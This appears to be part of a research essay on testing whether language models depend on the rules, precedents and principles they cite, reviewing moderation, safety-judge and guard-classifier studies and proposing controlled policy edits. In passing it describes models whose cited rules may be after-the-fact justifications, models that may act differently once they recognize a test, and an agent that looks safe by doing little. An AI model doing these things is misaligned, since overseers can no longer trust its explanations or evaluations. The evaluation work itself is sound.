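| Model | Human rights: expected | Human rights: observed | Supreme Court: expected | Supreme Court: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80 | 48.1 | 72 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72 | 51.9 | 61 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 53.3 | 87 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50 | 21.4 | 61 | 46.7 |
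| Gemma-3-12B | 56 | 43.3 | 72 | 66.7 |

The estimate is rough because it applies one accuracy figure to both questions and to a new set of cases. With 30 cases, each observed rate could easily be off by 15 points or more. But all ten observed rates fall below the expected ones, six of them by about 20 points or more. Ordinary legal mistakes could explain the results for Llama-3.1-8B on human rights and Gemma-3-12B on the Supreme Court, but not those for Qwen3-8B, which answered most questions correctly and still gave the same verdict for both authorities more than half the time.

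A change of verdict is also a coarser measure than a comprehensiveness score, because it misses any drop in probability that leaves the verdict the same.

### A reworded question and a meaningless authority

Any edit to the prompt can change a verdict. To measure this on the human rights task, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning or the article. On the human rights and Supreme Court tasks, they also replaced the second authority with a placeholder that has no legal standing. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

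| Model | Human rights: question reworded | Human rights: placeholder | Human rights: real article swapped in | Supreme Court: placeholder | Supreme Court: real area swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8 | 51.7 | 31.0 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3 | 46.4 | 58.6 | 36.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
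| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 60.0 |

For all five models, rewording the prompt changed fewer than half as many verdicts as swapping the article did. The models therefore respond to which article the question names, not only to changes in the prompt's wording. Without this comparison, a tester would count 14 to 23 percent of verdicts as evidence of dependence when they may be noise.

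Sadhu and colleagues treat the placeholder as a second measure of instability, and they report a mixed result because on human rights it changed the two Qwen models' verdicts more often than the real article did. But a state cannot violate a provision that has no legal force, so a careful model should switch from "violation" to "no violation". Half the original cases were violations of Article 8, so a perfect model would change about half its verdicts. Qwen3-14B changed 51.7 percent and may have been reasoning this way. Gemma-3-12B changed only 10.0 percent and may have kept finding violations of a provision that does not exist. A high placeholder rate could reflect either careful reading or instability, so only the reworded question measures noise.

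### Does a new case name remove the precedent?

The lowest rates came from the precedents, where 0.0 to 21.7 percent of answers changed. Sadhu and colleagues found a case name in 24 of the 30 excerpts and replaced it with "Doe v. Roe", leaving the rest of the excerpt and the five options unchanged.

An invented excerpt reads, "A landlord who leaves a flat without heating cannot collect the full rent. See *Hale v. Marsh*." One of the five options is "holding that a tenant may withhold rent while the heating is broken". A law student who has never heard of *Hale v. Marsh* can pick the right option from the excerpt's first sentence. This edit changes the name to *Doe v. Roe* but leaves that sentence in place, so the right answer stays the same. It is like renaming Rule 3 as Rule 9 in the moderation policy without changing its wording, which should not change any decision.

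The name would be informative only if the model remembered the case from its training and the excerpt revealed too little. A model that keeps its answer is therefore probably behaving correctly, and Qwen3-8B's rate of zero (18 unchanged answers out of 18) does not count against it. The higher rates do not necessarily show reliance on the name either. Llama-3-8B changed about five answers, but the researchers did not measure how many it would have changed after an inconsequential edit.

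Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the citation may be redundant rather than ignored, and they base their main argument on the other three tasks. But their abstract lists the precedent figures first among the signs that models name a rule without depending on it. A fairer test would be to rewrite the sentences around the citation so that a different option became correct.

### Repeating the authority's name

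A reader might expect a model that repeatedly cites Article 8 in its reasoning to depend on it more than a model that mentions it once. Sadhu and colleagues could check this because they also decoded the model's internal state at the end of each sentence to see which verdict it favored. The commitment step is their term for the earliest sentence after which the favored verdict never changes. They checked whether the model named the authority again at or after that step.

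On the Supreme Court task, Qwen3-14B named the authority again in every case and changed the fewest verdicts, 30.0 percent. Llama-3.3-70B named it again in 10.0 percent of cases and changed the most, 76.7 percent. Legal-Δ never named it again and changed 70.0 percent of its verdicts. With 30 cases per model, most differences between models in this study are too small to trust, but the difference in verdict changes between Qwen3-14B and Legal-Δ holds up after correction for the number of comparisons.

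A count of mentions therefore cannot rank models by how much they depend on an authority. The internal readings also cannot show whether a model decides before it names the authority. The models never committed before naming it, but they usually named it in their opening sentence, and the readings began only after that sentence.

### Rewording a policy without changing it

A platform or company writes its own policy and may reword it often, whereas legal authorities come from outside. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studies language models that act as safety judges, reading a record of an AI agent's actions and a written policy, then answering SAFE or UNSAFE. A sound judge should give the same verdict under two policies with the same meaning, and different verdicts when the policy becomes stricter or more lenient.

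The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways that kept its meaning. They rearranged sentences, replaced words with others of equal force ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), and moved exceptions out of the rules they qualify and into a section at the front. Three people checked the rewrites on six points, including scope, exceptions and burden of proof, and a rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed on all six.

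Weng and colleagues also ran the identical prompt three times, and some verdicts changed between runs even at the setting that is supposed to make outputs repeatable. They subtracted this rerun rate from the rate of change after rewording, so a negative figure means that rewording changed fewer verdicts than running the same prompt again. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Changed on rerun | Extra changes after rewording, average | Extra changes after moving exceptions | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
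|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

Accounting for the rerun rate changes the ranking of the judges. Rewording changed 7 to 9 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, which would make it look like the least stable judge, but almost all of those changes also happen when the model is rerun on the unchanged policy. Moving the exceptions did the most damage for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the Whitlock example, a platform that moved the words "without consent" from Rule 3 to a preamble could change some decisions without intending to.

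The judges' verdicts clearly depend on what the policy says. A more lenient policy changed 32.0 to 70.5 percent of verdicts, several times as many as rewording did, and 515 of the 516 changes went from UNSAFE to SAFE, as they should. These figures contradict Weng and colleagues' claim that the judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones and cannot tell them apart. The figures do support a more limited worry, that the verdict on a particular record may depend on how the policy is phrased. The averages in the table put that risk at between zero and about one record in 13.

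The paper also reports that 18 to 43 percent of all changes were unreasonable, meaning that they occurred on clear-cut records after a rewording that kept the meaning. This share is weak evidence about the judges because it depends on the experiment's design. Three of the five rewrites kept the meaning, and the researchers chose a main sample in which half the records were clear-cut. Changes spread evenly over all records and rewrites would put 3/5 × 1/2 = 30 percent in this category. GPT-5.6 Sol had 31 percent, although rewording caused it no extra changes.

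The judges output only a verdict, so the experiment tests their dependence on the policy as a whole. It still provides a baseline for tests of a cited rule. If a tester edits Rule 3 and 8 percent of verdicts change, the rewording alone might explain that result for a judge like Gemini 3 Flash.

### Editing one rule and keeping controls

In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) edited individual rules and worked out in advance which decisions should change. Jev-Guard is a small classifier, adapted from a 2-billion-parameter model, that reviews an AI agent's actions before they take effect. It selects the relevant policy from a tree of 73 policies and judges the action under it.

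In one test, an agent wants to email a public announcement to a partner company. The original rule allows such announcements to go to the company's own staff and to partners, and the edited rule allows only staff, so the right answer changes from compliant to violation. The same email to a member of staff serves as a control and should be compliant under both rules. The researchers built five families of such edits, covering recipients, publication, storage region, how long to keep data, and authorization for security work. Each family had six cases whose answer should change and six controls.

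Jev-Guard gives two outputs for each case. One chooses between "compliant" and "violation", and the other between "safe" and "unsafe".

| Output | Correct when the answer should change | Correct on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The compliance output was right on all 18 cases about recipients, publication and storage region, on three of the six about security work, and on none of the six about keeping data. In those last six cases, the edited rule lowered the limit from 90 days to 30 and the agent asked to keep data for 90 days, but the output remained "compliant".

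After this edit, the safety output switched from "safe" to "unsafe" in all six cases. In the controls, where the agent asked to keep data for only 14 days, the output was "unsafe" both before and after the edit. Under the original 90-day limit, the classifier therefore rated keeping data for 90 days as safe and keeping it for 14 days as unsafe, so it cannot have been comparing the number of days with the limit. Without the controls, it would have appeared to apply the rule correctly.

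The experiment is small, and the researchers wrote the cases themselves, so 21 out of 30 is not an estimate of how often Jev-Guard follows edited rules in practice. The results are all-or-nothing in four of the five families, which suggests that the kind of rule matters more than the number of cases. Presentation also mattered in a separate test, where the classifier had to pick a category for each of 24 actions. Listing the categories in reverse order reduced its correct answers from 23 to 18.

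Jev-Guard also shows how a cited rule can be irrelevant by design. The part of the system that allows or blocks an action does not read the selected policy or the diagnosis made under it. Hu and colleagues separate the diagnosis from the decision to block because an agent may have good reason to save a phishing email for an investigation. Editing the diagnostic rule would change the diagnosis but never the decision to block, so a notice that an action was blocked under that rule would always be false.

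### Changing the facts is a different test

A model can also pass a demanding test on rules without reading them. In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) trained a model called Certo to choose an action from a list, given a situation and the rules that govern it. The version they tested encodes the situation and rules separately from the actions. This is faster, but at first it made the model much worse at applying rules.

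The model was trained on pairs of situations that differ in one fact. In an example from the paper, the policy tells the model to release a payment but deny any request past the deadline. One request in the pair is within the deadline and the other is past it. Before training, the model got both situations right in 30 percent of the test pairs. Afterwards it got both right in 98.7 percent, and the test included combinations and wordings of rules that it had not seen in training.

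The policy is the same in both halves of a pair, so a model that had learned to deny anything past a deadline would score as well as one that applied the policy. Like the invented moderation model that removes home addresses out of habit, it would depend on the fact, not the rule. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not run the experiment that would settle it. That experiment would keep the facts and actions the same and change only the rule, with a deleted rule and a shuffled rule as baselines.

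The results on rules that people wrote for real documents give some reason for doubt. On 36 short questions, the model chose the right action 18 times before the training and 18 times after it. A version that reads the rules and each action together got 31 right. The training may have taught the model patterns specific to the artificial rules, but real documents also differ in length and vocabulary, so the results don't prove that the model ignores rules.

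### Quoting the policy after the decision

A more common way of studying cited rules is to ask the model which ones it used. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* with ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that the researchers labeled by hand. Their version of Bluesky's policy has 177 rules, including definitions of the moderation labels, the principles behind them, and detailed notes on scope and exceptions.

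The models first labeled each post. In the next turn, the researchers asked them for a short explanation and exact quotations of the policy text that led to the decision, and told them to justify their conclusion, not describe their reasoning process. On the posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 never quoted 50.3 percent of the rules and Qwen3.5 never quoted 47.5 percent. 40.1 percent of the rules were quoted by neither model.

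The models may still use the rules they did not quote. Majumdar and colleagues balanced these posts across nine labels, such as pornography, threats and rudeness, so rules on copyright or the sale of stolen goods would seldom apply. A rule can also affect a model's decision without supporting the verdict. For example, if an exception for satire makes a model consider a post more carefully before removing it, the model has no reason to quote the exception.

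When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 gave a post the same label, they tended to quote the same rules. The rank correlation between how often each model quoted each rule was 0.82 when they agreed on the label and 0.58 when they disagreed, where 1 means an identical order. One would expect this pattern if both models relied on the rules they quote, but post-rationalization would also produce it. Two models that labeled a post "rude" for other reasons and then searched the policy for support would find the same definition of rudeness.

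Two of the researchers compared the policy quotations that the models gave for posts on which the models disagreed. The researchers' agreement on which quotations were better was only fair, with a kappa of 0.25. Ratings of how well a quotation supports a decision are therefore an unreliable measure even of plausibility.

### How rare violations make decisions look stable

Majumdar and colleagues varied the policy itself, giving each model four versions that ranged from a list of labels with descriptions to the full policy with principles and detailed rules. They reported that 95 percent of Gemma 4's decisions and 96 percent of Qwen3.5's were the same under all four. Most of the policy therefore seems to have had little effect on their decisions.

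They measured this stability on 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which human annotators judged 27 (2.7 percent) unsafe. A model that approved every post without reading the policy would be 100 percent stable and 97.3 percent accurate. Gemma 4's decisions changed on 5 percent of the posts, or about 50, nearly twice the number that annotators judged unsafe.

The relevant posts are those a model flagged under at least one version of the policy. Gemma 4's precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 40 posts under the full policy, so only those 40 could have been flagged under every version. Its decision changed between versions for about 50 posts, some of which may be among the 40. This means its decision depended on the version for at least about half of the posts it ever flagged. The same calculation gives a similar share for Qwen3.5.

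The paper's other results support the same conclusion. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. These large effects are compatible with 95 percent stability because nearly every post is harmless under any version of the policy.

Majumdar and colleagues also replaced one whole policy with another. Llama Guard 4 is a safety classifier that its developer trained on a fixed list of harms. On a set of posts from verified organizations, all of which people judged safe, it flagged 15.3 percent with its own list and 4.5 percent with Bluesky's policy instead, so it does respond to the policy text. But on the random posts, its F1 rose only from 0.14 to 0.24, while the general-purpose model it was built from reached 0.44 with the same policy. A new policy in the prompt seems to only partly override the effect of its training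 on the original list.

### Agreement, coherence and dependence for moral principles

The experiments on laws and policies work because the tester can change the law or policy in the prompt. When a model cites a moral principle from its training, the prompt has no such text to change. The nearest equivalent in these studies is the principles section of Bluesky's policy, which has headings such as "Safety First" and "Respect Others". Adding it to the bare list of labels made Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 stop flagging about 1 to 2 percent of the random posts and start flagging about 1 percent that they had not flagged before. The section mixes broad principles with specific rules, including one that permits hunting and fishing, so the effect cannot be attributed to any single principle.

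When there is no text to edit, researchers may turn to properties that are easier to measure, such as citation overlap (whether two models, or a model and a person, name the same principle for the same case) and coherence (whether the principle supports the model's choice). Neither property shows whether the choice depended on the principle.

An invented case illustrates the difference. A patient has a serious illness, and her family asks the doctor not to tell her. Two models answer that the doctor should tell her, and both cite her autonomy, meaning her right to make decisions about her own life. Their cited reasons overlap completely, and both answers are coherent because autonomy is a good reason to tell her.

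The tester then adds a sentence saying that the patient has asked not to hear her diagnosis, so respect for her autonomy now favors silence. The first model changes its answer to silence, but the second still says the doctor should tell her. The second model's answer probably depended on something else, such as a general preference for disclosure, and it cited autonomy because autonomy supported the same answer.

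A reason that seems to contradict a model's answer may still be the one that decided it. Suppose a third model says that the doctor should tell the patient and cites the duty not to cause distress. That duty seems to support silence, but the model may have assumed that the patient would suffer more if she later found out that everyone had lied to her. If the tester adds that she could never find out, and the model switches to silence, then its answer did depend on avoiding distress. The explanation was hard to follow because it left out this assumption, but it named the principle that decided the case.

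## How to test one cited principle with controls

The studies of named rules each used only a few of the controls that a sound test needs. A full test of the Whitlock post and its citation of Rule 3 takes eight versions of the policy. All the figures in this example are invented.

### Preparing the prompt

The tester needs to get the model's verdict before asking for a citation, as Majumdar and colleagues did, so that nothing the model writes about Rule 3 can influence the verdict. Their follow-up message also asked for policy text when the model had left a post up, so a tester can check reasons for keeping posts as well as for removing them.

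The uncited control rule should be as long as the cited rule. Rule 3, "publishing a person's home address without consent", has seven words, but Rule 4, "undeclared advertising", has two. The tester therefore rewrites Rule 4 as "advertising a product without declaring the payment" and uses that wording throughout.

The whole prompt also has to reach the model. Rajput and colleagues found that 38 of their 67 harder multiple-choice items were too long for the input their models had been trained on. For one model, the end of the text was cut off, including the answer it was supposed to score. It got 7.9 percent of these items right, compared with 65.5 percent of those that fit. If Rule 3 is cut off from a long policy, deleting the rule won't affect the model's answer.

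### Eight versions of the policy

The table gives the probability of REMOVE for three invented models that all cite Rule 3. The text-only model applies the policy as written. The other two have a habit, learned in training, of removing home addresses. The mixed model also uses the rule, while the habit-only model ignores it.

| Version of the policy | Text-only model | Mixed model | Habit-only model |
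|---|---|---|---|
| All five rules | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rule 3 deleted | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Rule 4 deleted | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only Rule 3 kept | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only Rule 4 kept | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Rule 3 reworded | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Rule 3 reversed | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| No policy | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Running the full policy several times shows how much the output varies when nothing changes, as Weng and colleagues did with their safety judges.

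Deleting Rule 3 gives the ordinary comprehensiveness score. Deleting Rule 4 shows how much of that score any deletion would have caused, since both deletions shorten the prompt equally and leave a gap in the numbering. Basu and Chakraborty used random selections of words as the same kind of control for highlighted text, and Mendi and Bent used neutral filler for written reasoning.

If the rules have headings, the tester has to delete the heading along with the rule, because a heading such as "Home addresses" may be enough for a model to supply the rule from its training. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) describes two conditions that separate policy names from rule text. Both include the same five retrieved examples and no written rules, but one uses readable policy names and the other uses arbitrary identifiers.

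Keeping only Rule 3 gives the sufficiency score, and keeping only Rule 4 gives its control. In the mixed model, Rule 4, which is about advertising, supports removal almost as well (0.88) as Rule 3, which is about addresses (0.90), so Rule 3's high score comes from the habit.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used irrelevant text as a similar control in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, which studied a guard that predicts the consequences of an AI agent's actions and blocks risky ones. They replaced the predictions with empty, irrelevant, filler, corrupted or inverted content. With one model as the agent, the guard raised a safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100, and irrelevant content raised it by another 3.5 points. Inverted predictions gave a safety score of 90.1, but the task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7, so an agent can score well on safety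 by doing very little. A moderation model could likewise look strict by removing more posts whenever the policy confuses it, so the tester should also include posts that ought to stay up, such as one giving the town hall's address.

Rewording Rule 3 as "posting where someone lives when they have not agreed" tests whether the model reacts to the phrasing. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter moderation decisions on the same content. Sadhu and colleagues used rewording as a control for legal questions, and Weng and colleagues used it for whole policies.

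Reversing Rule 3, so that anyone may publish a home address, tests whether the decision changes with the rule's content. Hu and colleagues' edits to single rules come closest to this version. A tester can add a ninth version that reverses Rule 4 instead. If that also lowers the probability of REMOVE, the model is reacting to a strange policy rather than to the rule about addresses.

### The baseline without a policy

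The version with no policy shows what the model does by default. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) based their test on this baseline. They first tested two open-weight models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with no policy, asking them to answer REMOVE or ALLOW for 500 health claims and 500 posts from a hate speech dataset. They then gave each model a more permissive policy for the items it had removed and a more restrictive one for the items it had allowed.

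With Llama-3.1-8B, the permissive policy changed 50.9 percent of the removals in the hate speech set. The restrictive policy changed only 10.2 percent of the model's decisions to allow health claims. Barreto and colleagues call the unchanged share "alignment inertia" and treat it as resistance from earlier training.

That share overstates the resistance because it covers every item the model had removed or allowed, regardless of what the new policy required. The permissive hate speech policy still forbids explicit dehumanization, so a model that keeps removing such posts is following it. The permissive policy allows posts that the dataset labels offensive but not hateful, and the same model reversed 67.0 percent of its removals of those posts.

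The result on health claims is more convincing. The restrictive policy calls for removing false claims, yet the model reversed its verdict on only 17.2 percent of the false claims it had allowed. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be factual errors, because a model that thinks a claim is true has no reason to remove it under either policy. The tester should therefore write down the correct verdict for every post under every version before running the test.

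### The adjusted score

The adjusted score is the drop from deleting the cited rule minus the drop from deleting the uncited one:

adjusted score = (p_full − p_cited deleted) − (p_full − p_uncited deleted)

For the mixed model, the drops are 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04 and 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02, so the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02. For the text-only model, the adjusted score is 0.78 − 0.02 = 0.76.

Subtracting one drop from the other cancels the probability under the full policy. This leaves the probability with the uncited principle deleted minus the probability with the cited one deleted, here 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. The tester should also report both drops, because drops of 0.52 and 0.50 give the same difference but would mean that deleting any line of the policy sharply lowers the probability.

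One uncited rule is a weak control because it might matter for reasons the tester did not foresee. Deleting each of the four uncited rules in turn gives four drops to compare with the cited rule's. If the citation had no bearing on the size of the drops, and all five were equally likely to be the largest, the cited rule would still have the largest drop on about one post in five. A single post therefore proves little, but the cited rule would be very unlikely to have the largest drop on 60 posts out of 100 by chance.

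### When deletion and reversal disagree

The mixed model has an adjusted score of only 0.02, but reversing Rule 3 lowers its probability of REMOVE from 0.92 to 0.11. The model uses the rule's text, but it also applies the same principle by default when the rule is missing, so deleting the rule has much less effect than reversing it.

Rule 3 was not necessary for this removal, because the model would have removed the post without it. But if the platform amends the rule, the model's decisions will change to match. The reversal shows only that the model would have followed different wording, not that the original wording contributed to this removal.

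Neither deletion nor reversal changes much in the habit-only model, so its decision on this post does not depend on the policy text. The tester should then delete the address from the post, because a model that reacts to the insult would produce the same figures in all eight versions.

A failed reversal can also mean that the model cannot override what it learned in training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy fell to near the 50 percent expected from guessing when the premises in the prompt contradicted what the models had learned, and that extra training helped only marginally. A milder edit makes this failure less likely. The tester might add the address to the post, labeled as a registered business address, and change Rule 3 to allow such addresses. A model that follows the milder edit but not the full reversal is using the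 rule, within some limit set by its training.

| Adjusted score for deleting Rule 3 | Effect of reversing Rule 3 | What the results suggest | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Verdict flips | The decision depends on the rule's text | Posts that should stay up under both versions |
| Small | Verdict flips | The model reads the rule and also holds the principle without it | A milder edit to the rule |
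| Small | No change | The decision does not depend on the rule's text | Delete the address from the post |
| Large | No change | The model needs a rule about addresses, whatever it permits | Mention home addresses in a neutral sentence |
| Any | No larger than the effect of rewording | The test cannot separate the rule from its phrasing | More posts and more rewordings |

### Probabilities, repeated answers and flips

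When the tester can see probabilities, the calculation should include every form of the verdict. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, added up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", and compared the total with that of the negative answers on a logarithmic scale.

Using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), matters when a model is nearly certain, as it was in Mendi and Bent's experiments. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is only 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds, more than five times the log-odds change from 0.60 to 0.50. Log-odds can also exaggerate changes that no user would notice, so the tester should report both scales.

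If the provider hides the probabilities, the tester can ask the same question many times at the model's ordinary random setting and count the REMOVE answers. For a single post, telling 0.92 from 0.88 at the usual error rates takes about 880 answers per version. Telling 0.90 from 0.88, the adjusted score of the mixed model, takes about 3,800.

Repeated sampling is also the better method for a model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The reasoning may push the probability of that verdict close to 1, so you have to sample complete new answers, including the reasoning, to see how often the model would reach the other verdict.

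Users experience a change of verdict, or flip, but probabilities help to interpret a verdict that did not flip. Barreto and colleagues recorded the probability of the old verdict when a new policy did not change it. The averages ranged from 41.1 to 94.7 percent across eight combinations of model, subject and policy (their text gives 60.9 as the lowest, but their table has 41.1). An unchanged verdict at 95 percent is firm, while one at 41 percent could easily have flipped.

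### How many posts a test needs

Suppose that editing Rule 3 flips 30 percent of verdicts and rewording it flips 20 percent. The tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Those choices give the constants 0.84 and 1.96. If each edit gets its own set of posts, the number needed per set is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

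n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

The two sets together contain about 580 posts. With 30 cases per condition, as Sadhu and colleagues used, and a baseline of 20 percent, the true flip rate would have to be about 53 percent for the test to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

Pairing means applying both edits to the same posts. The calculation then depends on b, the share of posts that flip only after the rule edit, and c, the share that flip only after the rewording:

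n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] ÷ (b − c)²

| Posts that flip only after the rule edit (b) | Posts that flip only after the rewording (c) | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 14% | about 290 |
| 15% | 5% | about 150 |
| 10% | 0% | about 70 |

In the first row, the two edits flip posts independently, and pairing still halves the total from 580 to 290. In the last row, every post that flips after rewording also flips after the rule edit. Real tests probably fall between these rows, because borderline posts tend to flip after any edit. The formula is approximate and gives slightly low values for small samples.

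The tester can analyse paired results with the exact McNemar test, which counts only the cases where the two results differ. Sadhu and colleagues used it to compare models. On the human rights task, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B differed in 12 cases. Only the Llama model changed its verdict in 10 of these, and only the Qwen model did in the other 2. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) ÷ 4,096 = 0.039.

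That looks significant at the 0.05 threshold, but they made 15 such comparisons on the task, and a standard correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 15 = 0.0033. A tester with eight versions of a policy has the same problem and should decide in advance which comparison will settle the question.

Variants of one post are not independent cases, so ten versions of the Whitlock post are much closer to one case than to ten. When Rajput and colleagues estimated uncertainty for 300 items made up of 150 matched pairs, they resampled whole pairs.

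### What editing the policy cannot reach

When a principle exists only in the model's weights, the tester has to vary the case instead of the policy. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) keeps a moral rule and the two actions constant and changes one feature of the scenario, for example by making the hostages members of the decision-maker's family. It measures how much this changes the probability that the model chooses the action that breaks the rule. This shows which facts affect the decision, but several principles may make the same facts relevant.

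A provider's hidden instructions also make it harder to tell whether a response comes from the prompt or the weights. Barreto and colleagues chose models with public weights because a company may add confidential text before the tester's prompt. If it does, the "no policy" version may still contain a policy.

Interactions between rules are another problem. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating posts that combine images and text, one rule can shift the threshold at which another applies, override its effect, or set a condition that must be met before it applies. If the platform adds a rule that Rule 3 protects only private individuals, the added rule can't serve as an irrelevant control, even if the model never cites it.

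Two cited rules can also hide each other's effects, as the address and the threat did in the post about the bat. Suppose a model cites Rules 1 and 3 for that post. Deleting Rule 1 lowers the probability of REMOVE by 0.02 and deleting Rule 3 lowers it by 0.01, but deleting both lowers it by 0.72. The tester therefore has to delete cited rules together as well as one at a time, and testing every combination of five rules takes 32 versions of the policy.

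The procedure assumes that the model treats the test like ordinary work. No real platform would let people publish a stranger's home address, so a model may recognize the reversed policy as a test and answer differently than it would in use. Milder edits, a new session for each version and ordinary posts mixed in among the test cases make the test harder to recognize, but they cannot show that the model failed to recognize it.

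### Changing the model's internal state

With access to the weights, a researcher can leave the prompt alone and change the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while processing the text. This avoids broken sentences and gaps in the numbering. It also lets the researcher study principles that the prompt doesn't state.

Shi asked models whether actions were acceptable, either "given the social rule that" something holds or "considering the outcomes". A simple classifier learned to tell the two kinds of question apart from the internal state, and its weights gave a direction, v. Shi then added a multiple of that direction while the model was answering, a technique called steering:

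h ← h + α × v

Here h is the internal state at one layer and α is the strength of the push. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering with α = 40 shifted the log-odds of a positive versus a negative answer by an average of 1.7, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random directions. The random directions serve as controls, like the uncited rule, because they show how much effect a push of that size has in an arbitrary direction.

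Removing the direction had almost no effect, so Shi claims that the direction is sufficient to shift judgments but not that it is necessary. "Sufficient" here means that adding the direction is enough to shift the answer, which is not what it means in the sufficiency score.

This evidence does not show that the direction represents a cited principle. On questions that invoked neither rules nor outcomes, the direction did not predict which style of reasoning the model used (the correlation was −0.056). On newly written questions, the classifier identified the framing 59.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.0 percent for a plain keyword search. The direction may therefore reflect the wording of the question more than any moral principle.

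Two other studies intervene on more specific content. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers with a separate direction for each moral foundation, and with smaller features inside it, to test whether they can shift behaviour in a targeted way. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching, which copies parts of the model's internal state from one run into another. The task is the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money. Copying features from a run with a generous prompt into one with a selfish prompt shifted the allocations strongly towards generosity, and the reverse copy also had the predicted effect.

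Interventions may not transfer between models. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, located information about ethical frameworks, such as duty or outcomes, at layer 63 of 81 in one model of about 70 billion parameters and layer 17 of 81 in another. Steering erased the link between keeping to one framework and answering correctly in the first model but strengthened it in the second. They also found that only 16.4 to 17.8 percent of four-step reasoning traces kept the same leading framework throughout. Another language model scored the frameworks, and the leading one typically got only about 35 of 100 points, so some changes of leading framework may be slight. Still, an answer that cites one principle may have drawn on several.

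For Rule 3, a researcher could run the model on the full policy and on a version with the rule reversed, then copy the internal state at the reversed rule's words into the run on the original. The two wordings need the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. If the verdict flipped, that would be direct evidence that the model's processing of those words drives the decision. Sadhu and colleagues describe this kind of patching as a more direct test of legal authorities, but they did not run it.

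Testing the mixed model would require two interventions at once. Suppose a researcher finds a direction for privacy and removes it while Rule 3 is still in the prompt. The rule's text would still support REMOVE, so the probability of REMOVE might hardly change, just as it hardly changed when the tester deleted only the text. A more informative test removes both the direction and the rule, and compares the result with removing the rule and a random direction.
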